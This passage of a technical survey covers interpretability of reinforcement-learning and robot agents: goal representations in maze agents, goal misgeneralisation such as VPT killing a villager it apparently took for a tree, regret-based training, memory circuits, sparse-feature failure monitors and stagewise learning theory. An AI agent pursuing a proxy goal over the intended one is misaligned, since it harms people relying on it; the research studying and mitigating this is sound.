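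One argument for the goal reading is that the later layers use the marked location as a place to go. If they always do so, "where the cheese is" and "where to go" are the same variable in this network, and editing it redirects the agent under either reading. But the agent never had a reason to avoid cheese, so the two readings make the same predictions in these mazes, much as the two goals did in training. Studying an agent that sometimes has to approach an object and sometimes has to avoid it would distinguish the readings, because a signal for location should stay the same in both situations while a signal for the goal should change.

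### When the desired return is an input

A decision transformer nearly provides this test. It learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, given the observation and the return the agent went on to earn. Afterwards, a user can enter a desired return, and the network chooses actions that would typically lead to it.

In 2023, researchers traced the desired-return input through a very small decision transformer, with one layer and two attention heads. In its grid game, reaching a green square earns up to 1, and walking into a wall or a moving obstacle earns −1. The desired return carried no information about where the square was, but it changed whether the agent approached or avoided it. With a desired return of 0.9, the agent went to the square and avoided obstacles. With 0, it avoided both, and with −1, it walked into obstacles and avoided the square.

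The researchers removed some of the usual nonlinear steps from the network so they could add up each component's contribution to the score for moving forward relative to turning right. A high desired return raises this score, and one attention head passes that influence on when the square ahead is empty. When an object is in the way, the head attends to the observation instead, which lowers the score. Without this head, the agent walked into obstacles even when the desired return was 0.9.

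At a desired return of −1, no single component represented "avoid the goal", because different components kept the agent off the green square in different situations. Removing the other attention head made the agent enter the square from above, but not from the left, where the feed-forward layer had kept it out.

The way the game encoded objects also influenced what the network learned. The game used 8 for the green square, which was the goal, and 6 for an obstacle, so an obstacle's value was three quarters of the goal's. Early versions of the network avoided the green square along with the obstacles.

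The researchers presented this work as a proof of concept. It shows that a network can keep its goal separate from information about where things are, but they built that separation into the inputs. A network trained only on reward would have to develop it by itself.

### A villager mistaken for a tree

VPT, the Minecraft agent, poses the same problem on a larger scale. It takes between 3 and 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, yet its transformer receives only the last 6.4 seconds of play. Jucys and colleagues plotted the attention weights of all 64 heads to find out how the agent keeps track of the task. Most attention went to the last three or four frames and to a few older ones, such as the moment when a block broke or a message appeared about a new tool. They speculate that these key frames indicate which stage of the task the agent has reached. The agent does depend on memory, because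 it barely managed to chop one log when they reset its memory after every frame.

They also set each of the 8,192 outputs of the attention heads to zero, one at a time, in every frame of a 15-second recording. Zeroing a single output changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain, meaning that the probability wasn't already close to 0% or 100%.

In the same study, Jucys and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and logs and used invisible barriers to keep it still. They based the test on the known tendency of image-recognition networks to rely on incidental features. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. They describe this as goal misgeneralisation, but the attention analysis does not establish the cause. VPT may still have had the goal of collecting wood and misidentified the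 villager as a tree, or it may have learned to attack anything brown under leaves. Either explanation would fit the behaviour they observed.

One simple safeguard blocked every attack unless the agent assigned it a probability of at least 99%. With this safeguard, VPT left the villager alone and chopped a real tree in a preliminary trial, but it later got stuck while trying to dig and could not finish its task.

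### Does the same training produce the same goal?

Jucys and colleagues compare their study to a biology laboratory with a single rat, since another VPT trained from a different random starting point might treat the villager differently. Mini and colleagues have a similar problem. They checked their behavioural statistics on other networks but describe the cheese channels of only one.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, as if it had learned to pursue yellow things. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

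The explanation seems to lie in how the agents receive images. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to detect the yellow line through either channel. A green line looks just like the training line in the green channel but doesn't stand out in the red channel. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek used black backgrounds and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although their training differed only in the random seed. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line. "It pursues yellow things" is therefore a poor description of what these agents learned, even though it fits the original experiment.

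In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. Their agents learned to reach one object with a particular colour and shape, and many then trained on a different object. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The preferences were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which one the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the earlier experiments, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

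Their model adds up a value for each of an object's features. Training raises the total value of the goal object to a fixed level $v^*$. In simplified form, the feature values $w$ change by

$$\Delta w = \frac{v^* - \phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

where $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for every other feature. Suppose $v^*$ is 4 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A black cross is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to "black" and 1 to "cross". The final values are 2 for "red", 3 for "cross" and 1 for "black". The red cross is now worth 5 and the black cross 4, so the agent would prefer its old goal to its new one. The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another.

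The model used 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents and predicted their preferences better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also worked for agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains little of the variation. Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random seed, and the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that other seeds could change some of the preferences. The feature values describe behaviour, and Brown and Young did not look for them in the networks' activations.

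### Training against goal misgeneralisation

The most direct remedy is to train the agent in some situations where the intended goal and its substitute call for different actions. Langosco and colleagues studied a platform game in which the coin originally lay at the right-hand end of every level. Placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But designers may not know which situations to include, and ordinary training may give them too little weight if they are rare.

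In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proposed choosing training levels by the agent's regret. On the five-square grid, suppose the coin is on E in 99% of levels and on A in 1%. An agent that starts on C and always goes right gets an average return of 0.891 out of a possible 0.9, so its average regret is only 0.009 and training has little left to correct. Minimax-regret training instead trains the agent as if an adversary picked the levels where it does worst. The adversary would always put the coin on A, where the regret is 0.9.

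Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy may pursue the wrong goal if training only gets it within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return and the revealing levels make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all levels. They also proved that if training instead gets the policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mixture of the levels. This follows because a perfect policy that can see the whole level has zero regret everywhere, so an approximately optimal one has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level.

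In practice, the adversary is a program that estimates regret, stores the levels with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them. The researchers tested this in three maze games, including one with the cheese usually in the top-left corner. In that game, ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. The most advanced method, which edits stored levels and is given the true best return, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a simpler version of the cheese game to study how policies change during training.

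The guarantee assumes an ideal adversary, and real ones fall short. An adversary that only replays levels it has already encountered cannot help if it never encounters a revealing one. In a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past results, which were misleadingly low on the revealing levels. The approach also requires the reward to be correct in unusual situations, where designers are most likely to have made mistakes.

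A readable policy can help designers notice the problem. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. Unlike the trees that VIPER extracts, this tree is the agent's policy, so its rules determine each action. It solved the training grid without learning to look for the goal. Retraining with random positions for the goal and the lava produced a readable tree that solved the new grids too. When a network succeeds after retraining, it is harder to tell what it has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested only behaviour, so their agents may have lost the tendency to head for the corner, or may have kept it alongside a stronger tendency to pursue the cheese.

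## Agents with memory and robots that move continuously

The chess, Sokoban and maze agents see everything that matters in each observation and pick one action from a list. The earlier experiments relied on both conditions, but a robot usually meets neither. Its camera shows only part of the scene, and its action is a set of numbers that control how an arm moves.

### Why causes and actions are harder to locate

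Under partial observability, an agent must act from memory as well as from what it currently sees. For example, an agent might see an arrow at the start of a corridor, walk ten steps, and then turn left or right at a junction. The junction looks the same whichever way the arrow pointed, so a saliency map of that view can't explain the turn. The difference is in the agent's recurrent state. A researcher has to trace the arrow's influence through ten updates of that state, and editing the state at the third step may have no visible effect until the last step.

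*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing benchmarks mostly test whether agents can retain information and neglect whether they can rewrite it. An agent that sees an arrow, and later a second arrow that contradicts it, has to replace what it stored. A probe that decodes the first arrow from the network's state doesn't explain what would make the network overwrite it.

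Continuous actions cause a different problem. In chess, researchers measured how an intervention changed the log-odds of one move. A robot policy often outputs an average $\mu_k$ for each number $k$ in the action and draws the actual movement from a bell curve around it:

$$\log \pi(a|s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{a_k-\mu_k(s)}{\sigma_k}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is a fixed spread. No exact movement has a probability above zero, and two movements that differ by a hair are practically the same choice. Researchers therefore track something coarser, such as the direction of movement. If the average is 0.2 cm to the right and the spread is 0.1 cm, the arm moves right with a probability of 98%. An intervention that shifts the average to 0.2 cm left lowers this to 2%.

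Many policies also output several future actions at once, in a sequence called an action chunk. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, used the differences between successive actions to measure how smoothly seven robot policies move. They warn that a failing robot can look smooth because it barely moves. For one policy, such failures made up 9.3% of all episodes.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

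DreamerV3 learns from reward but, unlike the Sokoban agent, it also learns an explicit model of its environment. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) gives the core of this model as

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t|h_t,x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t|h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation, $h_t$ is the memory, $z_t$ is a compressed description of the present, and $\hat z_t$ is the model's prediction of $z_t$ without access to $x_t$. These predictions let the model continue a sequence without new observations, and the actor and critic train on such imagined sequences. In the corridor, information about the arrow would enter $z$ at the first step and $h$ at the second, and would then have to remain there through every update until the junction.

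DreamerV3 uses its memory, $h$, both to choose actions and to reconstruct the current observation (*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, 2026). The memory may therefore hold details that help reconstruct an image but never influence an action, so finding information in $h$ is weak evidence that the agent uses it to choose actions.

Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, reports that the agent stores memories in a sparse code and relies on small subnetworks to store and act on them. Sobotka found these subnetworks with differentiable circuit extraction. Methods of this kind usually attach an adjustable score $s_i$ to every parameter $\theta_i$, turn the score into a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and minimise

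$$L(m \odot \theta) + \lambda \sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_i}}$$

The first term measures how badly the network performs when each parameter is multiplied by its $m_i$. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every parameter that is kept. Gradient descent adjusts the scores but not the parameters, and at the end the researcher rounds each $m_i$ to 0 or 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a parameter is kept if removing it would raise $L$ by 0.05, but removed if that would raise $L$ by only 0.002.

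Masking parameters suits agents with memory because the parameters are the same at every step. One mask therefore covers how the agent stores, keeps and uses a memory, whereas a researcher who patches activations has to choose which time steps to patch.

Sobotka's smallest subnetworks retained full task performance with 0.16% of the original parameters. Such a subnetwork is sufficient for the task, but this doesn't establish that the complete network works the same way, because several different subnetworks might each be sufficient. Removing the subnetwork and keeping the rest would test whether the agent needs it.

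The search for a mask is also a form of training, with one yes-or-no choice per parameter. In Sobotka's results, for example, the circuits appeared early in training, and undertrained models improved when the circuits were applied to them as masks. A mask can therefore add skill that the unmasked network did not show, perhaps by removing parameters that interfere. Learning a mask for an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the final performance comes from the search.

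Sobotka then used the circuits to change the trained agent's behaviour by gradient descent, succeeding 90% of the time on average. These interventions provide evidence beyond the circuits' sufficiency. But gradient descent can change behaviour through many sets of parameters, so the success rate doesn't support the claim that memory acts in the circuit unless edits to equally many parameters elsewhere do worse or cause more side effects.

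*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* reports a related result for goals. After little success with another approach, the researchers tried sparse fine-tuning, which changes only a few parameters, and found small subsets of parameters that determine which rewards the agent pursues. Here too, the parameters take new values, so the result shows where a goal can be changed, but not necessarily where the original network computed it.

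### Foraging agents in ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied memory in an agent without a world model. They built ForageWorld, a survival game on a 96×96 grid of which the agent sees only a window of 9×11 squares. Cows live in patches that run out as the agent eats, lakes never run dry, and predators chase the agent on sight. Every episode has a new layout. The reward at each step depends on four quantities $x_k$, namely health, food, drink and energy:

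$$R = 0.1\Big(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \mathrm{sign}(x_k - 5)\Big)$$

The agent receives 0.5 when all four are above 5 and 0.3 when one has fallen below. (The paper's text says that the reward is positive only when all four are above the threshold, which doesn't match the formula.)

The agent was an actor-critic network with one recurrent layer of 512 units, trained for three billion steps. An extra output estimated its position relative to its starting point, and training penalised the squared error of this estimate. The reward did not explicitly include exploration, but the trained agents began each episode by walking loops from the start, each in a new direction, and later walked directly between food patches they had found. An agent without the recurrent layer got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, so the task requires memory.

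To find out how agents choose a patch, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 revisits by five agents. They took the moment of choice to be 50 steps before the agent ate. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and slightly avoided those with more predators. These preferences leave most of each choice unexplained. The reported log-likelihood implies that the model gave the actual choices an average probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

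The researchers next trained linear probes, which they call decoders, to estimate the agent's past and future positions from its recurrent state. They trained a separate decoder for each number of steps back or ahead, using the first 75% of each episode, and tested it on the rest. The decoders beat their baseline up to 50–100 steps into the past and the future. In a later account under the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the result for future positions a strong indicator of planning.

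That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. The baseline is the average distance the agent moves, which is roughly the error from predicting that it stays where it is. But an agent that often returns to its starting point is more likely to move towards the middle when it is far out. A decoder could learn this tendency from the current position alone and beat the baseline even if the agent has no plan. A fairer baseline would be a second decoder given only the current position and recent movement, which would show whether adding the recurrent state improves the predictions.

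The extra training objective matters here as well. In agents trained without it, the decoders did no better than chance at recovering past or future positions. Those agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and their patterns of movement hardly changed. So the network did not develop a readable code for position from reward alone, and the patterns of movement do not depend on such a code. The objective seems to help with long-distance navigation, but comparing differently trained agents doesn't isolate what the position code does inside one of them.

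Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning, and the decoding supports at most the first, that the agent forms plans. The study found no routes that the agent had rejected, and the researchers did not edit the recurrent state.

### Sparse features that predict failure in robots

The ForageWorld work lacks interventions, but researchers have run them on robot policies called vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so experiments on them are more informative about continuous action than about learning from reward.

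Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA, a widely studied policy of this type, at ten simulated household tasks. Just over half of the attempts succeeded. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on first-layer activations averaged over the image, then predicted failure from each feature's average over 40 steps. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.81 with the features and 0.80 with the raw activations, so the autoencoder kept the relevant information.

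A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues restored saved states of the simulator and let the policy try again from each. They defined the point of no return as the point after which at most 10% of these new attempts succeeded. Before that point, the features scored 0.71 and the raw activations 0.65, with widely overlapping intervals. An alarm that caught 88% of failures in time also went off in 64% of successful attempts. A stricter alarm reduced false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of failures in time.

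Part of the score may come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% to put two moka pots on a stove. For an equal mix of these two tasks, a predictor that knew only which task was under way would score 0.84. The scores for all ten tasks need to be compared with such a predictor, but the study's baseline always predicts the more common outcome, whatever the task. Some features do seem to follow behaviour. One was most active when the arm had stalled near an object, and 29 of the 30 attempts that activated it most strongly, across four tasks, failed. The researchers did not test whether changing a feature would change the outcome.

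### Clamping features while the robot moves

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) connected failure detection to such a test, using the policies OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5. Swann and colleagues had earlier found that most sparse features in robot policies respond only to particular episodes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to averaging activations over a whole frame, which Rogers and colleagues also did in part. Ahmed's group instead encodes each image patch, word and action position separately.

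They gave features names from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next" or "bowl grasped". A name counted only if it was correct at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, both on the original recordings and on new ones. For OpenVLA, the new recordings included a task that was not in the autoencoder's training data, and some names still met the 90% threshold there. The same procedure produced no names when applied to single neurons, random directions or an untrained copy of the policy.

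To test whether a feature affects the policy's actions, the researchers clamped it, holding its activation at a high value at every step of an attempt. For 12 of 14 movement features in OpenVLA, clamping raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features barely moved the arm.

In π0.5, clamping a feature moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Clamping the feature for movement along +x lowered the share of such steps from 36% to 6%, whereas clamping random features gave 48%. Directions from ordinary probes also pointed the wrong way, although steering with a probe's vector had worked in the Sokoban agent. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. A feature can therefore predict a movement reliably and still make that movement less likely when clamped, which only an intervention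 can reveal.

To detect failures, the researchers summarised how long each named feature had been active and how often it switched on and off, then fitted a linear score to these summaries. The table compares this score with a monitor that uses all activations. The brackets show the share of successful attempts with a false alarm.

| Policy and task | Named features | All activations |
|---|---|---|
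| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

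The named features do about as well as the full activations, and they let a person see what set off the alarm. In simulation with π0.5, the alarm typically came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor. The results on the real robot are consistent with chance, partly because an operator stopped each failing attempt within about two seconds.

Because the score is a sum, it divides exactly into contributions from each named concept. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the monitor reports a decision to close the gripper too early. The contributions explain why the monitor raised an alarm, but they may not explain why the policy failed. A language model used them to write short diagnoses, which named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA. A fixed rule applied to the same record did about as well.

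Clamping also left open whether changing the features that move the arm would prevent a failure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates features associated with "state hallucination" from those associated with clean successes, and reports that unlearning reduces the hallucination.

### How strong the evidence is in each case

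| Study | Correlation | Sufficient subnetwork | Changed behaviour by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, ForageWorld | Position up to 50–100 steps away | Not tested | Only by training agents without memory or the position objective |
| Sobotka, DreamerV3 | Sparse memory code | 0.16% of parameters | Edits succeed 90% of the time |
| Rogers and colleagues, OpenVLA | Failure, AUROC 0.81 | Not tested | Not tested |
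| Ahmed and colleagues, three robot policies | Named features and failure | Not tested | 12 of 14 features in OpenVLA; reversed in π0.5; simulation only |

The most specific interventions are on policies trained by imitation. Ahmed and colleagues predicted which way each feature would move the arm, and their results on π0.5 showed that these predictions could be wrong. Sobotka instead chose edits by searching for parameters that would produce the desired behaviour. For a comparable test of memory in a reward-trained agent, researchers could write the location of a different food patch into the ForageWorld agent's recurrent state, without changing what it sees, and check whether it walks there.

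## How decision circuits form during training

The circuits described so far come from networks that had finished training. Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static, although a learning process produced everything inside it. Researchers can study that process with checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. They can apply the same test to each copy to find out when a concept or plan first appears and whether the agent's behaviour changes at the same time.

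### When AlphaZero acquires its concepts

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero's network for a million steps. Each step adjusted the parameters using 4,096 positions from recent self-play games, and every 1,000 steps the latest version of the network began playing the self-play games. For a series of checkpoints, they trained new linear probes on the same positions from human games. The training procedure for the probes also stayed the same, so any change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

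A probe's score doesn't show how a concept relates to the network's evaluation of a position. The researchers therefore also fitted a simple formula to the output of the value head at each checkpoint:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w\cdot c + b)$$

Here $c$ lists the values of several concepts in a position, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The weights $w$ show how strongly each concept predicts the network's evaluation at that point in training. The table shows both kinds of result alongside changes in how the network opens a game.

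| Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to predict the network's evaluation |
| 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to contribute slightly |
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learns most of the importance of material |
| 16,000 | Probes for Stockfish's total score begin to improve |
| 25,000–60,000 | The network adopts the common opening moves |
| 32,000 | Probe scores for many concepts start to rise quickly, and king safety, threats and mobility gain weight |
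| 128,000 | The probe score for Stockfish's total levels off, and piece values approach the usual ones |

Training also weakens or removes some concepts. Stockfish's imbalance score, which rates the combination of pieces each side has, received a small weight at 32,000 steps, but that weight soon fell back to about zero. Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers after 100,000 steps. A concept that a probe finds at one checkpoint may therefore have no role in the finished network.

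The network's choice of openings changed abruptly. For the first 25,000 steps, it gave White's 20 possible first moves roughly equal probabilities. Then, within about 30,000 steps, it settled on moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. Over a similar period, the combined probability of Black's four most popular replies to the king's pawn move rose from 20% to 80%. By the end of training, the uncertainty about White's first move had fallen from 4.32 bits to 2.86 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely moves.

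Human play changed in the opposite direction, from 0.33 bits in games before 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because human records mostly contain games by relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's records include the games it played as a beginner.

Vladimir Kramnik, the former world chess champion, compared four checkpoints before seeing any of the other results. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version, which he thought evaluated material only crudely. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and 1 loss, which he attributed mainly to better evaluation of king safety. He found the 128,000-step version better than the 64,000-step version at predicting which attacks would succeed. (The paper reports 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for this last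 match, which add up to 80 games instead of the stated 100.) His order of material first and king safety later matches the order of the weights.

McGrath and colleagues hypothesise that the network needs these basic concepts before it can recognise good openings. AlphaZero's training could produce this effect, because the value head guides the search that the policy head learns to copy. But the same self-play games train both heads, so better games could have improved the concepts and the openings together. The researchers did not remove a concept from a checkpoint to see whether the openings would develop without it.

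According to McGrath and colleagues, the size of the parameter updates fell to a tenth of its previous value after 100,000 steps, shortly before many scores levelled off. This reduction may explain the levelling off, but it came too late to explain the rapid changes around 32,000 steps.

A second training run learned the concepts at similar times, but separate runs did not always choose the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. Two of four fully trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the alternative a probability almost as high.

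### When plans appear in the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their Sokoban agent every million steps during the first 50 million of its 250 million steps of play. At each checkpoint, they measured the F1 score of probes for the two plan concepts, the agent's future steps and its future box pushes. They also measured how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when it had to stand still for five steps first.

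The two measurements were strongly correlated. The agent reliably benefited from thinking steps only once the probes could decode the plan concepts well from its last layer. Results were similar for the other layers. The agent's ability to improve its decoded plan while standing still also appeared early in training, at about the same time as the benefit.

Many things increase during training, so strong correlations across checkpoints are easy to find. Suppose a probe's F1 scores after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 million steps were 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. Their correlation with the number of steps would be 0.95. They would correlate just as strongly with anything else that grew at a steady rate, even if it had nothing to do with planning.

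The labels cause a further problem because in Sokoban they depend on what the agent does later in the episode, whereas in the chess study they came from fixed positions. An agent that wanders at random early in training is hard to predict from any activations, and it becomes more predictable as it learns to solve levels. Part of the rise in F1 could come from this change in behaviour. Probes trained on the raw board at each checkpoint would show how large that part is.

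The timing is still useful evidence for the planning account. If the agent had benefited from thinking steps long before the probes could read a plan, the benefit would have needed another explanation. The timing also adds to the evidence from experiments on the finished agent, in which writing a different plan into the activations changed the agent's route. A stricter test would compare training runs in which the plan concepts appear at different times. If the benefit depends on the plans, it should appear when they do. Researchers could also erase the plans at an early checkpoint and measure whether the benefit disappears.

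*Position* (2026) argues that researchers can be confident in a link between a structure and a behaviour when the link holds throughout training and in different settings. It also describes how studying training overturned an earlier interpretation. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of image, and they had seemed a promising basis for explaining the networks. A later study found that they were a remnant of early training, which researchers would have missed by studying only the finished network.

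### A theory of learning in stages

The chess and Sokoban studies describe when things change but do not explain why an agent would keep one policy for a long time and then quickly adopt another. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues propose an explanation in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which they first published in January 2026 and have since revised. Their theory replaces the single network that moves through training with an idealised learner that considers all possible parameter settings at once. After $n$ episodes, the learner gives each setting $w$ a weight

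$$p(w|D_n) \propto \varphi(w)\,e^{-nG_n(w)}$$

where $D_n$ is the record of those episodes, $\varphi(w)$ is the weight before any experience, and $G_n(w)$ is an estimate of the setting's regret. This distribution of weights is called a generalised posterior. An ordinary Bayesian posterior depends on how probable each setting makes the data, and this one depends on regret instead. If one setting has a regret 0.01 higher than another's, its relative weight falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 episodes.

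The episodes come from earlier versions of the policy, so the estimate needs a correction:

$$G_n(w) = \frac{\rho_1 g_1 + \rho_2 g_2 + \dots + \rho_n g_n}{n}$$

Here $g_i$ is the regret of episode $i$, meaning the best expected return from its starting situation minus the return the agent got. The factor $\rho_i$ is the episode's probability under the setting $w$ divided by its probability under the setting that produced it, so an episode that $w$ would make twice as probable counts twice. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, leaving only the action probabilities.

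So far, low regret is all that matters. But each policy corresponds to a whole region of parameter settings, and a region with many good settings can outweigh one with a few excellent ones. The local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$, measures how quickly the good settings run out. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) defines it through the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Leaving out a slowly changing factor, this volume shrinks as

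$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

For a single parameter $w$ with a loss of $w^2$, the settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum lie between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Their volume is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and $\lambda$ is the exponent, 1/2. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter near the minimum, so $\lambda$ is 1/4. Adding a second parameter raises $\lambda$ if that parameter also has to be exactly right, but not if it has no effect on the loss. The coefficient $\lambda$ therefore roughly measures how precisely training has to set the parameters, and a policy with a low coefficient is simple in this sense.

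### Deriving the critical amount of experience

The total weight of a region $U$ around a policy is

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nG_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$$

A rough argument gives its size. Let $G$ be the regret of the best setting in the region. A setting whose regret exceeds $G$ by much more than $1/n$ contributes almost nothing, because the exponential makes its weight tiny. The settings that count therefore fill a volume of about $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, and each contributes about $e^{-nG}$. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

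$$F = -\log Z_n(U) \approx nG + \lambda\log n$$

A region with lower free energy has more weight. With more experience, the first term, which penalises regret, grows in proportion to $n$, while the second, which penalises complexity, grows only with $\log n$.

Now compare a simple policy that has a regret of $G_1$ and a coefficient of $\lambda_1$ with a better but more complex one that has $G_2$ and $\lambda_2$. Let $\delta G = G_1 - G_2$ and $\delta\lambda = \lambda_2 - \lambda_1$, both positive. Then

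$$F_1 - F_2 \approx n\,\delta G - \delta\lambda\log n$$

The simple policy has more weight as long as this difference is negative. The two are equal at a critical number of episodes $n^*$, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

For example, suppose the complex policy has a coefficient 30 higher and a regret 0.05 lower than the simple one. The ratio of these differences is 600, and $n^*$ is about 5,100. The change around that point is sudden because free energy is a logarithm. By the formula, the simple policy has about 250 times the weight of the complex one after 5,000 episodes. After 5,250 episodes, only 5% more, the complex policy has about 250 times the weight of the simple one, although neither policy has changed.

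The formula also offers an explanation of goal misgeneralisation. In the earlier example, where the coin moves in 1% of levels, an agent that always went right had an average regret of only 0.009. If going to the coin required a coefficient 30 higher, $n^*$ would be about 35,000 episodes. The less often the coin moves, the smaller the difference in regret and the longer the formula favours the simple policy of always going right.

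### Stages in a cheese-finding agent

Elliott and colleagues predicted from the theory that ordinary training would also move through plateaus separated by rapid falls in regret, and that the local learning coefficient would rise at each fall. They tested this on a 13×13 grid with walls around the edge, leaving 11×11 open squares. A mouse starts on one open square and has to reach cheese on another. Reaching it after $T$ steps gives a return of $\gamma^{T-1}$.

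The researchers placed the cheese on a random square with probability $\alpha$, the mixing parameter, and in the top-left corner otherwise. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly instead of estimating it from play.

The agent was a convolutional network with 15 layers and a policy head but no value head. It learned by the simplest policy-gradient method, which omits the value estimate from the update given in the first section. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the policy typically passed through three phases. Elliott and colleagues estimated the coefficient in each phase for 25 networks trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$:

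| Phase | What the mouse does | Average coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

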